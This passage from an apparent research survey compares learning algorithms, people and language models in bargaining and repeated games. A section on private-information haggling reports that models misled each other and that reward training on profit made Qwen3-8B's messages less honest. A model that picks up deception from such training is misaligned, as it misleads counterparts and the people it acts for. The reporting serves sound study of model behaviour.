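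In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in Fischer's dissertation, *Essays on Repeated Strategic Interactions and the Organization of Multinational Firms*, communication raised joint profits, nearly all of the increase went to the high-cost firm, and the equal split was the only bargaining solution that fitted the results. Low-cost firms earned more when participants had won that role in a contest than when the researchers assigned it at random, so people seem to care whether an advantage is deserved. A Q-learner's behavior can't reflect this concern, because it learns only from its own profits and has no information about whether its rival earns more or less.

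In *An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric*, Mason (2018) analysed the choices of 25 pairs who played at least 35 rounds in a similar market without communicating. He estimated that, in the long run, low-cost players produced 33.2 units and high-cost players 24.5, compared with 36 and 24 in the competitive equilibrium. Total output was therefore about 4% below the competitive level, compared with about 17% below for Martin and colleagues' Q-learners.

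At those quantities, the low-cost player earns 53.0 per round instead of the competitive 54.0, and the high-cost player earns 26.8 instead of 24.0. Mason calls the high-cost players "tougher negotiators". They gave up nothing and benefited from the low-cost players' restraint. Among Q-learners, high-cost firms also gained more relative to their competitive profits. The main difference is that people gained little in total.

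More practice might have helped the human participants. The Q-learners trained until their preferred actions had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013) had people choose quantities for far longer than most experiments do, without knowing how payoffs depended on their choices. Output reached highly competitive levels within 50 rounds, but it began to fall by round 100 and eventually dropped to highly collusive levels. These participants could see every firm's profits, which may have helped them.

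### How a threshold stops falling

The ultimatum game reduces the division problem to a single offer. A proposer offers the responder part of a surplus, here worth 1. If the responder accepts, they split it as proposed, and otherwise both get nothing. A responder who cares only about the payoff should accept any positive offer. But suppose the responder must set an acceptance threshold before seeing the offer. If the threshold is 0.4, the proposer's best offer is 0.4, and against that offer no other threshold earns the responder more. The same reasoning applies to other thresholds, so any division can be an equilibrium.

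Kamp, Liebman and Fish (2025), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of No-Regret Learning for Equilibria in Bargaining Games*, studied which division no-regret learners reach when they play this game repeatedly. Their learners use a rule called follow-the-regularised-leader. After each round, a learner finds out what each of its possible actions would have earned against the other side's strategy, and adds this to a running total for that action. It then chooses the probabilities x for its next action that maximise

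η × (total payoff of x) − ½ × (squared distance between x and a reference point).

The learning rate η sets how strongly past payoffs count. The distance term pulls the learner toward its reference point, which can be a particular offer or threshold. If the reference point is zero, the term favours spreading probability evenly. An action whose total payoff falls far enough behind the others is played with probability exactly zero.

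Suppose offers and thresholds are multiples of 0.1, and the responder currently chooses each threshold from 0 to 0.4 with 20% probability. An offer of 0.4 always succeeds and leaves the proposer 0.6. An offer of 0.3 leaves 0.7 but succeeds only 80% of the time, so it earns the proposer 0.56 on average. Lower offers earn even less. The proposer therefore shifts toward offering 0.4.

While the proposer still makes some offers below 0.4, a threshold of 0.4 earns the responder less than lower thresholds do because the responder rejects those offers, so it becomes less likely to use that threshold. Once the proposer stops making offers below 0.4, every threshold from 0 to 0.4 earns the same 0.4, so the responder gains nothing by lowering its threshold further.

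The outcome depends on which side adjusts first. With D equal steps and a highest remaining threshold of k/D, the proposer prefers to meet that threshold as long as its probability is above

1/(D − k + 1).

In the example, D is 10 and k is 4, so the figure is 1/7, or about 14%. A responder that demands 0.4 in only 15% of rounds can therefore get 0.4 every time. If the probability falls below 14% before the proposer has settled, an offer of 0.3 becomes more profitable. The resulting rejections then drive the probability of the 0.4 threshold to zero, and the same process begins at 0.3.

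Kamp and colleagues prove that the highest threshold can only fall, so it must eventually stop falling. When the reference points are zero, the learners get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium from any starting strategies. According to the proof, this could take an astronomical number of rounds, but 8,000 were always enough in simulations of this game.

### Starting points decide the shares

The theorem doesn't identify which division the learners will reach, so the researchers tried every combination of starting offer and starting threshold under various settings. The table shows the responder's final share for three pairs of reference points, with 30 steps and a learning rate of 0.5.

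| Proposer's reference point | Responder's reference point | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Offer 1/6 | Demand 1/2 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Offer 1/2 | Demand 29/30 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

Across all the experiments, the responder's share ranged from 0.05 to 0.80, although the game and the learning rule never changed. Starting with a high threshold helped the responder only sometimes. In the three settings above, the responder ended up with at least its starting threshold in 23%, 47% and 30% of combinations.

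A high reference point was not enough for the responder either, since the responder that the learning rule pulled toward demanding 29/30 never got more than half. When the learning rate was small, the responder's share always equalled the lower of the two reference points, so a high demand helped only if the proposer's reference offer was also high. The responder got more than half in most combinations only when the proposer's reference offer was above one half.

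The responder's final threshold is just the level that remained when the proposer stopped making low offers. An observer who saw only the final rounds, in which the proposer offers 0.4 and the responder would refuse some lower offers, would not see this, and the responder would seem to be defending a standard of fairness.

A few low offers would distinguish a learning responder from one that refuses on principle, because the one refusing on principle would keep refusing. Suppose the responder that chooses each threshold from 0 to 0.4 with equal probability has equal running totals and a learning rate of 0.5. One offer of 0.3 then cuts the probability of the 0.4 threshold from 20% to 8%, and a second cuts it to zero.

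Unlike the Q-learners that never learn that defection pays, the responder here learns what every threshold would have earned, and it correctly treats the high threshold as harmless. It has no incentive to drop or keep its demand, and it is free to do either. Freezing the policy would commit the responder to that demand.

### Learned threats

Kamp and colleagues also studied a game with two rounds of offers. If the responder rejects the first offer, it makes a counter-offer, but by then the surplus has shrunk from 1 to δ. Each strategy now includes plans for situations that may never arise, such as what to do after a low first offer, and these plans can work as threats.

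A threat is credible if the player would still want to carry it out when the time came. The responder makes a credible threat if it would reject any offer below the equilibrium offer and its planned counter-offer is a best response to the proposer's strategy.

The proposer can make a threat that isn't credible. Suppose offers are multiples of 0.2, δ is 0.55 and the proposer offers 0.4. The responder could reject this and offer the proposer a fifth of what remains. If the proposer accepted, the responder would get 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, more than 0.4. The proposer would get 0.11 by accepting and nothing by refusing. But if its strategy is to refuse such a counter-offer at least 10% of the time, the responder expects less than 0.4 from making it and accepts the first offer.

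Both kinds of threat emerged in the simulations without anyone programming them. The non-credible ones probably persist for the same reason a high acceptance threshold does. As long as the responder accepts the first offer, a plan to refuse counter-offers doesn't affect the proposer's payoff, so the proposer has no reason to drop it.

The threats work because each learner gets full feedback on the other's strategy, including its plans for situations that haven't arisen. Like Schelling's bet, a threat works only if the other side knows about it. Two people bargaining can usually discover a plan to refuse only by making an offer that triggers it or by being told.

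The responder's highest share was lower when δ was smaller. Its counter-offer is then worth less, so it accepts smaller first offers.

### People learning to yield

Kamp and colleagues compare their results with experiments in which people typically offer 20–50% of the surplus. If both sides choose their starting strategies to do as well as possible, the responder gets 20% in two of the three settings in the table and 17% in the other. Like people, the learners offer more than the minimum, but their offers are near the low end of the typical human range.

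People who play many rounds come much closer to an equal split. In *Learning (not) to yield*, Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2013) had 128 students play 100 rounds, dividing 10 points in each round. As in the simulations, proposers chose an offer while responders chose a threshold. Students kept the same role throughout but played with a randomly assigned partner each round, within a group of four proposers and four responders. Offers averaged 4.97 points and thresholds averaged 4.79.

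The researchers expected the division to depend on who gave way first. If responders learned to accept low offers before proposers learned that such offers fail, proposers would never need to raise them. In the opposite order, responders would never need to lower their demands. Who gives way first also determines where the learners' threshold stops changing.

Proposers had more reason to adjust than responders did. If a proposer offers 4 and the responder demands 5, the proposer could have earned 5 by offering one more point, and the responder could have earned 4 by demanding one less. If the proposer offers 5 and the responder demands only 4, the proposer could have earned one more point by offering 4, but the responder couldn't have earned more.

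The choices fit this account. Among participants who changed their choice at least once, the correlation between such regrets and the next change was about 0.5 for proposers and 0.3 for responders. At first, about 60% of choices were for an equal split, and this share rose during the first half of the session. Telling participants the median offer and demand in the rest of their group made little difference.

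In the last few rounds, responders lowered their demands. Apparently, many had been refusing low offers to protect future ones, and stopped once few rounds remained. Since each responder faced only four proposers, a reputation for refusing could have brought it better offers. Few proposers took advantage of the lower demands.

Forty-eight of the 128 participants, including 21 responders, chose 5 in every round. Most offers were at or close to 5, so insisting on 5 rarely led to a rejection. These responders may have been refusing lower offers on principle, but their consistency shows little about how much they would have given up for an equal share. Testing that would require a long series of low offers, as it would for the program.

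### When tough demands survive

In the ultimatum game, only one side makes an offer. Nguyen and Andreozzi, in *Tough Behavior in the Repeated Bargaining Game*, simulated the Nash demand game, in which both sides make demands. Two players simultaneously each claim 8, 5 or 2 points out of 10. If the claims add up to 10 or less, each player gets what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Each strategy consists of a first claim and a response to each of the nine possible outcomes of the previous round, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 strategies. A strategy stays fixed during a match. Between matches, some members of the population copy strategies that have done well, and a few switch at random.

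When each match lasts one round, claims of 5, an equal split, come to dominate the population and are almost impossible to displace. When matches last longer, the population still divides equally much of the time, but periods with worse outcomes keep recurring.

In the mildest of these, the most common strategies claim 8 in the first round and then fall back to 5. Two players who do this lose the first round and share equally afterwards. Some of these strategies keep claiming more than 5 if the partner concedes, so opening with 8 also helps them find partners to exploit.

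In the worst periods, over a third of the population always claimed 8. They got 8 from partners who gave way and nothing from each other, and the average payoff fell below 2.5. A simplified population shows how this can last. Suppose a fraction h always claims 8 and everyone else claims 2. Claiming 2 always yields 2, while claiming 8 yields 8(1 − h) on average. The two claims do equally well when h is 75%, and everyone then averages 2, although they would all get 5 if they made equal claims. A lone newcomer who claims 5 succeeds only against the quarter who claim 2 and averages 1.25, so fair players do well only if there are enough of them to meet each other.

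Patience makes the problem worse. Suppose a player can get 5 in every round now, or get nothing for n rounds and then 8 in every round after the partner gives way. Holding out is at least as good as accepting 5 if 8δ^n ≥ 5. At δ = 0.50, it isn't worth holding out for even one round. At δ = 0.90, it is worth holding out for up to four rounds, and at δ = 0.99, for up to 46. In the simulations, equal division was very stable at low values of δ, while the bad periods recurred as δ approached 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a higher δ makes it easier to sustain cooperation.

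Holding out is worthwhile only if the partner eventually yields, as Abreu and Gul's flexible bargainers do. Selection can preserve a strategy that always claims 8, because its gains against partners who yield make up for its losses against copies of itself.

Memory can also turn tough bargaining into lasting inequality between groups. *Society in simulation* (Nguyen, 2019) describes a model by Axtell, Epstein and Young in which agents carry coloured tags and remember how agents of each colour have played. Equal claims were very stable without the tags, but with them the population spent much more time in unequal or wasteful states.

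People also hold out even when it hurts both sides. In *Power Asymmetry and Escalation in Bargaining*, Vollstädt (2011) notes that experiments have regularly found repeated rejections and costly delays, even when both sides have complete information. In Vollstädt's own experiment, unequal power increased this escalation, and having participants consider the other side's perspective did not reduce it.

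## Language models and people in bargaining games

People often hold out even when this leaves both sides worse off, but several language models make generous offers and settle quickly. These offers may be generous because of the human writing the models were trained on, their later training as helpful assistants, or the wording of the prompt.

Most bargaining experiments with language models use one-off bargains. Because a one-off bargain can include several offers, these experiments can show whether a model sticks to its opening demand, but not whether it would keep the same strategy over many bargains with the same partner, who could learn to exploit it.

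### Trading coloured chips

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade chips in groups of three. Each game used two, three or four colours of chip, and each player started with ten of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone. The other colours were worth between $0.10 and $1.00 a chip, with different values for each player, and players knew only their own values.

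On each turn, one player offers some chips of one colour in exchange for chips of another. The other two players decide simultaneously whether to accept, and if both do, a random draw picks the one who trades. Each player proposes three times, so a game has nine proposals. The researchers paid people the increase in the value of their chips in one of two games.

Suppose Ann values blue chips at $0.20 and Bob values them at $0.90, while both value green chips at $0.50. If Ann gives Bob ten blue chips for ten green ones, she gains $3.00 and he gains $4.00. If she asks for only five green chips, she gains $0.50 and he gains $6.50. The total is $7.00 either way, because the price affects only how they share it. Qian and colleagues measure a group's success by this total, as a percentage of the highest total possible without leaving any player worse off than at the start.

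The researchers then had programs play the same games from the same starting positions, with only one kind of program in each group. The language models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. The researchers also wrote "Bayesian agents" for this game. Each agent keeps a list of the values the other players might have, and removes those that don't fit the trades those players have accepted or rejected. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, and accepts any trade from which it gains. The table shows results for the game with three colours.

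| Group | Share of highest possible total | Proposer's average gain per accepted trade | Chips offered per chip requested, accepted trades | Chips offered per chip requested, rejected trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 | 1.08 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

People and GPT-4o achieved similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they requested and to keep a moderate gain. In completed trades, GPT-4o offered many more chips than it requested, and some of its proposals would have lost it money. Copies of GPT-4o usually accepted each other's proposals, while people rejected each other's more often and Bayesian agents did so frequently. Qian and colleagues don't give overall acceptance rates.

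GPT-4o's generosity did little harm to its group because every player was equally generous. A copy could get back what it gave away as proposer when another copy proposed. The generosity's one drawback was that GPT-4o often traded chips early and then lacked them when a better offer came along. Generosity would probably have hurt GPT-4o much more with a Bayesian agent as a partner, but the researchers didn't mix the groups.

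The models' instructions were to make as much money as possible and never propose a trade at a loss, so GPT-4o wasn't following an instruction to be kind. Some of its bad proposals may have come from arithmetic errors. People saw on screen what their chips would be worth after a proposed trade, whereas the models had to calculate this when proposing. Asking GPT-4o to generate several proposals and choose among them made little difference.

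Qian and colleagues suggest that the models' style comes from training on cooperative dialogues, a lack of feedback on results, and a learned aversion to unequal outcomes. They didn't test these explanations. Not all the models tended to concede, either. About 90% of the proposals from two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, were to trade one chip for one chip.

### Dividing money at different stakes

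The ultimatum game, with its single take-it-or-leave-it offer, measures generosity more directly. In the University of Chicago working paper *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six language models play it for imaginary sums of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The researchers asked each model either to play for itself or to advise a person, and described the other player as a person or another AI. In separate trials, they asked for the lowest share a responder should accept.

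| Model | Average share offered | Average lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

People offer a little over 40% on average, and their most common offer is an equal split. Both Llama models and Mistral often offered well above half, which Araujo and Uhlig call "Altruistic Mode." The models' explanations tended to present rejection as the main danger. For example, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 out of $10 and give an AI $9. Choosing that over an equal split makes sense only if the other side would reject $5 at least 80% of the time. Araujo and Uhlig caution that a model's explanation may not reflect how it arrived at the offer.

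For players who care only about money, the best percentage to offer doesn't depend on the amount at stake. Offers from four of the models, however, fell by 5 to 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the stakes. GPT-5 mini's offers barely changed, and Gemma's rose.

The prompt could matter even more than the stakes. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that the larger Llama model offered another AI about 92% of $10 when playing for itself, but only about 20% when advising a person. Its weights were the same in both cases, so it was able to make a low offer. The prompts didn't tell the models to earn as much as possible, and a model playing for itself has no use for the money, so giving it away may show only that the model had no reason to keep it. That can't explain Mistral's advice, which was about equally generous with a person's money.

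Low offers aren't necessarily good bargaining either. If people reject all offers below 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, GPT-5 mini would earn nothing from most of its offers to them.

More recent models can also be generous in one situation and greedy in another. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) ran simulations in which players were assigned greedy, fair or selfless beliefs. When assigned greedy beliefs, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed an equal split to fair and greedy responders but kept about 90% when the responder was selfless.

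Araujo and Uhlig's design can't show whether the model would persist with an offer after feedback. They cleared the model's context before each of the 50 repetitions of a prompt and didn't tell it whether anyone had accepted its offer. Similar answers therefore show only that the model responds consistently to the same words.

### Where the generosity might come from

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback could make a model too accommodating for a negotiation. In this method, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer, which tends to be polite and helpful, more likely. But Araujo and Uhlig didn't compare models before and after such training, so their results can't confirm that it has this effect.

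Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well language models predict people's decisions, rather than how the models themselves play. They compared 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model, trained only to continue text, and a version with further training, usually including training on human preferences. For each of 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, they measured the probability that each model gave to each option.

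Base models predicted people's choices better than further-trained models in 75 of 79 comparisons on bargaining over a sum of money, and in 25 of 26 on haggling over a price. But in games played only once, the further-trained models were the better predictors about four times as often as the base models. They also did better in the first round of the longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the training favours behaviour that people approve of, which is a worse guide to what people do once they start to reciprocate and retaliate. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) also reports that further training made models worse at predicting human choices, across three model families.

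These results make it more plausible that later training changes how a model bargains. They don't establish that this training causes concessions, because a model can predict a tough response without giving one itself. Testing this would require base and further-trained versions of the same model to bargain against the same opponents. Since first and later rounds differed, a model's behaviour in a one-off ultimatum game may also not carry over to repeated bargaining.

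### Bargaining with private information

Real negotiators often don't know how far the other side will go. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies this with a buyer and a seller, both played by the same model. The buyer has a highest price it will pay, and the seller has a lowest price it will take. In every round, both name a price and send a message at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they have no deal after six rounds, both get nothing.

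Suppose the seller of a bag of rice won't take less than $1.80 and the buyer won't pay more than $2.40. They have a surplus of $0.60 to divide, and the Nash bargaining solution is an equal split at a price of $2.10. The researchers varied whether each side knew the other's limit or only the range it came from. Related models in game theory predict that a side with better information will get most of the surplus, since it knows how much the other can concede. In all five language models tested, the less informed side did better.

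| Model | Buyer's share when both know both limits | Buyer's share when only the seller knows both | Seller's share when only the buyer knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 58% | 64% |

The opening offers help explain this. A buyer who knew the seller's limit was $1.80 typically opened just above it, at about $1.87. A buyer who knew only that the limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 typically opened near $1.38, which the seller could not accept. Uninformed sides opened beyond the other's limit in about two-thirds of trials. They then conceded more than they would have with full information, but they started from such an extreme offer that they still finished ahead. Informed sides made slightly softer opening offers than usual and conceded more.

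Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare the uninformed side's ignorance to a commitment and cite Schelling's point that weakness can be strength in bargaining. The resemblance is limited, because nothing bound the uninformed side to its opening price, and it soon moved away from that price. It did well because the informed side made concessions even though it knew the price was unrealistic.

The models were willing to mislead each other, but the informed side's messages did little to get it a better price. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated the honesty of these messages from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (complete openness). The averages were mostly between 1.0 and 1.3, which means misleading but technically true.

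Each trial was a new bargain, and the models had no memory of earlier ones. Within a bargain, they did not hold firmly to their opening demands. When both sides knew both limits, buyers and sellers each opened by asking for about 88% of the surplus on average, and by their last offer buyers had given up 35 percentage points and sellers 43.

### Training a model on its profits

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to earn more. In each training step, it played 64 scenarios 16 times each. Its reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if it made no deal. The researchers ranked the 16 attempts at each scenario by reward and adjusted the model to make the better ones more likely. They used two versions of this method, GRPO and CISPO. In some runs, they trained only the buyer or only the seller.

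Training made the model a much tougher bargainer. Training a better-informed buyer moved the average price in its favour by 45% of the surplus. Training a better-informed seller raised the average price by 35% of the surplus with GRPO and 47% with CISPO. The CISPO seller's average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average when it made a deal. But this seller closed 28 percentage points fewer deals than it did before training, which offset some of its gain from higher prices.

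Honesty also fell, by about 0.35 points for trained buyers and by 0.44 to 0.72 for trained sellers, although nothing in the reward referred to deception. The CISPO buyer seems to have learned that misleading messages help, since its price advantage almost disappeared without messages. The CISPO seller relied more on extreme prices. Without messages, it could still charge them, but its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5% in one condition.

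The honesty scores are approximate. In a check of 20 trials, GPT-5.2 gave the same score as a human rater only 27% of the time. But a second judge model, GLM 5.2, ranked 16 experiments in almost the same order as GPT-5.2 did, so it is more certain that honesty scores declined than by how much.

When the same trained model played both sides, the pair did worse overall than before training. Prices favoured the seller, and more negotiations failed. In one condition, the share of the available surplus that the two sides captured together fell from 90% to 83%.

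### A disposition, not a fixed limit

Training only one side is a version of the test in which an agent resumes learning against a fixed partner. The trained buyer found a more profitable strategy, so its earlier behaviour was not a best response. Incentives alone therefore can't explain that earlier behaviour. Commitment doesn't explain it either, because the model hadn't bound itself to bargain softly.

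Extra training made Qwen3-8B bargain hard, so a model of this size is capable of it. Before that training, Qwen3-8B may have been unable to bargain hard because it had never been trained in a setting where tough offers earned more, much as some Q-learners never learn that defection earns more. Or it may have been able to bargain hard but disposed not to. The larger Llama model supports the second explanation, because changing its prompt was enough to make its offers much lower.

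The models' tendency to concede is therefore better described as a habit learned in training than as a fixed limit. Training here means everything that shaped the models' weights, including their original training on human writing. Reinforcement learning can remove a habit whatever its source, so its success doesn't show that the habit came from human feedback.

The evidence also comes from different models. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only Qwen3-8B, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Before training, it didn't show the advantage for the uninformed side that they found in the other five models. Nobody has shown that the same training would remove GPT-4o's generosity in the chip game. If arithmetic errors caused part of that generosity, giving the model a calculator might reduce it more than changing the incentives would.

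A disposition can still persist in practice. A model will tend to make the same concessions in every new negotiation until a developer retrains it or someone finds a prompt that changes its behaviour.

### Do people bargain differently with AI?

People may also behave differently when they know they are bargaining with a machine. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, studied this with 78 participants in Osaka. A third of them bargained with each other and the rest with GPT-5.4, and all of them knew whether their opponent was a person or the model. Each participant played ten rounds of a game in which two players divide 100 points.

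The first player makes an offer. The second player can reject it and make a counteroffer, which the first player can reject and follow with a final offer. Each delay reduces the value of both players' points. The first player's points are worth 0.6 of their original value at the second stage and 0.36 at the third, while the second player's are worth 0.4 and 0.16.

Players who care only about points can work out what to do by reasoning backward from the final stage. There, the first player can keep nearly everything, which is worth about 36. The second player's counteroffer must therefore give the first player 60, since 0.6 × 60 = 36. That would leave the second player with 40, worth 16. So the first player should open by offering 16, and the second should accept.

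Almost nobody opened that low. People offered an average of 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. They accepted 85% of offers below 50 from people and 86% of those from the model. As first movers, they earned an average of 56 points against GPT-5.4 and 51 against each other.

In half of the sessions with GPT-5.4, a participant's pay could depend on what the model had earned from someone else. In those sessions, people accepted 98% of the model's offers below 50, although they didn't offer it significantly more. Fu and colleagues suggest that rejecting an unfair offer feels different when it may reduce another person's pay. Blonski and colleagues had found that people cooperated less with a program than with each other. Fu and colleagues' result suggests that such differences depend partly on who receives the program's earnings.

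GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 cases, close to what people offered each other. It rejected about 16% of people's opening offers. Its counteroffers then gave the other side an average of 58 to 59 points, whereas people's counteroffers averaged 27 to other people and 19 to the model. The model's counteroffers were very close to the 60 that theory recommends, though Fu and colleagues call them generous. The rejections are harder to justify, because in 40 of 41 cases the model's counteroffer would have earned it less than the offer it had just refused.

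Players in this experiment repeated the game without an ongoing relationship. People who played each other changed partners at random after every round, and GPT-5.4 remembered nothing from earlier rounds. People could still learn from experience. Their opening offers fell by almost one point per round, and they became more willing to accept low offers.

GPT-5.4 offered 40 in both the first and tenth rounds, but its prompt did not include a record of earlier rounds. The matching offers show that it responds consistently to the same prompt, but they don't show whether it would keep offering 40 after learning that people accept less. To test that, researchers would have to include the record in its prompt and have it play the same partner again.

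## Language models and people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In most of the bargaining experiments, the language model started each bargain afresh, so its steady offers were weak evidence of how it would treat a partner it met repeatedly. Experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma provide better evidence because the model receives a record of earlier rounds with the same partner and can reward or punish what that partner did.

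In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 participants at laboratories in Lancaster and Birmingham each played seven repeated games against either GPT-5.2 or other people. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.80, so games lasted five rounds on average.

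These conditions favour cooperation. Cooperation can be an equilibrium when the continuation probability is at least 0.35, and it is risk dominant at 0.65 or above. A player has reason to start by cooperating even if there is only a 28% chance that the partner follows grim trigger rather than always defecting.

Participants knew whether they faced an AI chatbot or a person. GPT-5.2 had access to the full history of the current game but not to earlier games. Some participants could not communicate with it, some could chat freely once before the first round, and some could chat before every round. Pairs of people could also chat before every round.

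| Partner and chat | Participants' cooperation, all rounds | First rounds only | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 58% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before play | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat every round | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| Another person, chat every round | 76% | 83% | 80% |

A single chat raised cooperation with GPT-5.2 by 35 percentage points, and further chats added less than one point. In 2024, Dvorak and Fehrler used the same payoffs with pairs of people and found that chatting every round raised cooperation 11 points more than a single chat did. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later chats to repair cooperation after a defection, and that cooperation with GPT-5.2 seldom needed repair.

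The sessions without chat and those between people took place in Birmingham, and the others in Lancaster. A difference between the two groups of students is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points. It could more easily explain the 8-point gap between GPT-5.2 and human partners, which was marginally significant (p = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

### Who defects first

Without chat, GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating in 98–100% of games, while participants did so in 58%. Cooperation broke down in 64% of these games, and the participant defected first in 99.6% of the breakdowns. These percentages imply that GPT-5.2 defected first in one game out of 378. With chat, breakdowns were less common, and the model caused 3–13% of them.

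Without chat, GPT-5.2 almost always punished a defection by defecting in response. Its punishment lasted 2.4 rounds on average, and in about six cases out of ten it continued until the game ended. A defector gains 7 points at first and then loses 13 in each round of mutual defection, so one round of punishment is enough to deter defection if the continuation probability is at least 0.54. GPT-5.2 usually punished for longer than one round. People punished less often, in 32–72% of cases, and for only 0.5 to 1.5 rounds on average. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so the figures for people paired with it may rest on few cases.

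Without chat, tit-for-tat was the strategy that best fitted GPT-5.2's choices. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates can expect 150 points per game, and one who always defects can expect 105. At the experiment's exchange rate, the difference is worth £3.60 in the one game that counted for payment. Anwar and Georgalos nevertheless estimate that 40% of participants always defected when they couldn't chat.

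### The strategies people used

| Strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Trigger with two rounds of punishment | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

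Chat almost eliminated the strategy of always defecting. Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that people who can chat every round reciprocate with a human partner but cooperate unconditionally with the AI.

The second conclusion is less secure. Every strategy in the table except always defect prescribes the same moves until someone defects, and with GPT-5.2 and chat every round, only 16% of rounds came after a defection. Human partners defected more, so they gave participants more occasions to show that they would retaliate. Some participants who seemed to cooperate unconditionally with GPT-5.2 may never have had a reason to stop. The difference in the share of people who always cooperated is also uncertain (p = 0.062), although the difference for tit-for-tat is clearer (p = 0.001).

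### Promises and threats

Anwar and Georgalos report that players kept 94–98% of their promises to cooperate if the partner did, but carried out only 50% of their threats to punish. These percentages combine messages from people and from GPT-5.2, and the model wrote most of the relevant ones, although Anwar and Georgalos describe the result as a finding about the participants.

In the condition with chat every round, players tested 108 of their partners' threats by defecting. Participants playing GPT-5.2 made only about 14 threats in that condition, tested or not, so at least 94 of the 108 came from the model. GPT-5.2 must therefore have carried out between 43% and 57% of its tested threats. It also made nearly all the conditional promises.

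The pairs of people provide better evidence about human promises. In these pairs, players cooperated 85% of the time after sending a message that committed to a choice, compared with 78% after sending other messages. People's messages were thus only slightly informative about their next choice, while GPT-5.2's promises were highly reliable.

The model may have dropped so many threats because the next chat gave the defector a chance to make amends before the punishment began. When players could chat every round, punishment lasted only 0.85 rounds on average. If both players defect during a punishment of that length, the defector loses about 9 points after discounting, slightly more than the 7 points gained by defecting. Punishment was therefore still a deterrent, but a much weaker one than without chat.

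Like S#, GPT-5.2 announced what it would do. In chats before play, 98% of its contributions stated a rule for the game, compared with 21% of participants' contributions. About half of the model's contributions described tit-for-tat. However, announcing a rule did not bind the model to it, and the model dropped threats it had made, which counts against describing its behaviour as commitment.

### Incentive or habit

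GPT-5.2 retaliates, so it is able to defect, but it might still never consider defecting first. Steady cooperation with a partner who never punishes would not show whether it considers this unless researchers also forced it to defect once, and nobody did.

GPT-4, an earlier model, did exploit a partner once it knew how the partner would play. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. When the researchers told it in advance how the program would play, it defected in all ten rounds, which earned it the most points. When they instead told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in the third round.

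GPT-5.2's cooperation in the experiment with people also made sense given the incentives. Even without chat, an estimated 60% of participants used a strategy other than always defecting, far above the 28% needed for cooperation to be a sensible opening move. A model with a habit of cooperating and one that had worked out the incentives would have opened the same way, so telling them apart requires changing the incentives.

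### Removing the future

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared one-shot and repeated versions of several social dilemmas using six language models, including GPT-5.2. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points, but did not name the game or give the actions meaningful names. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the cooperator gets none.

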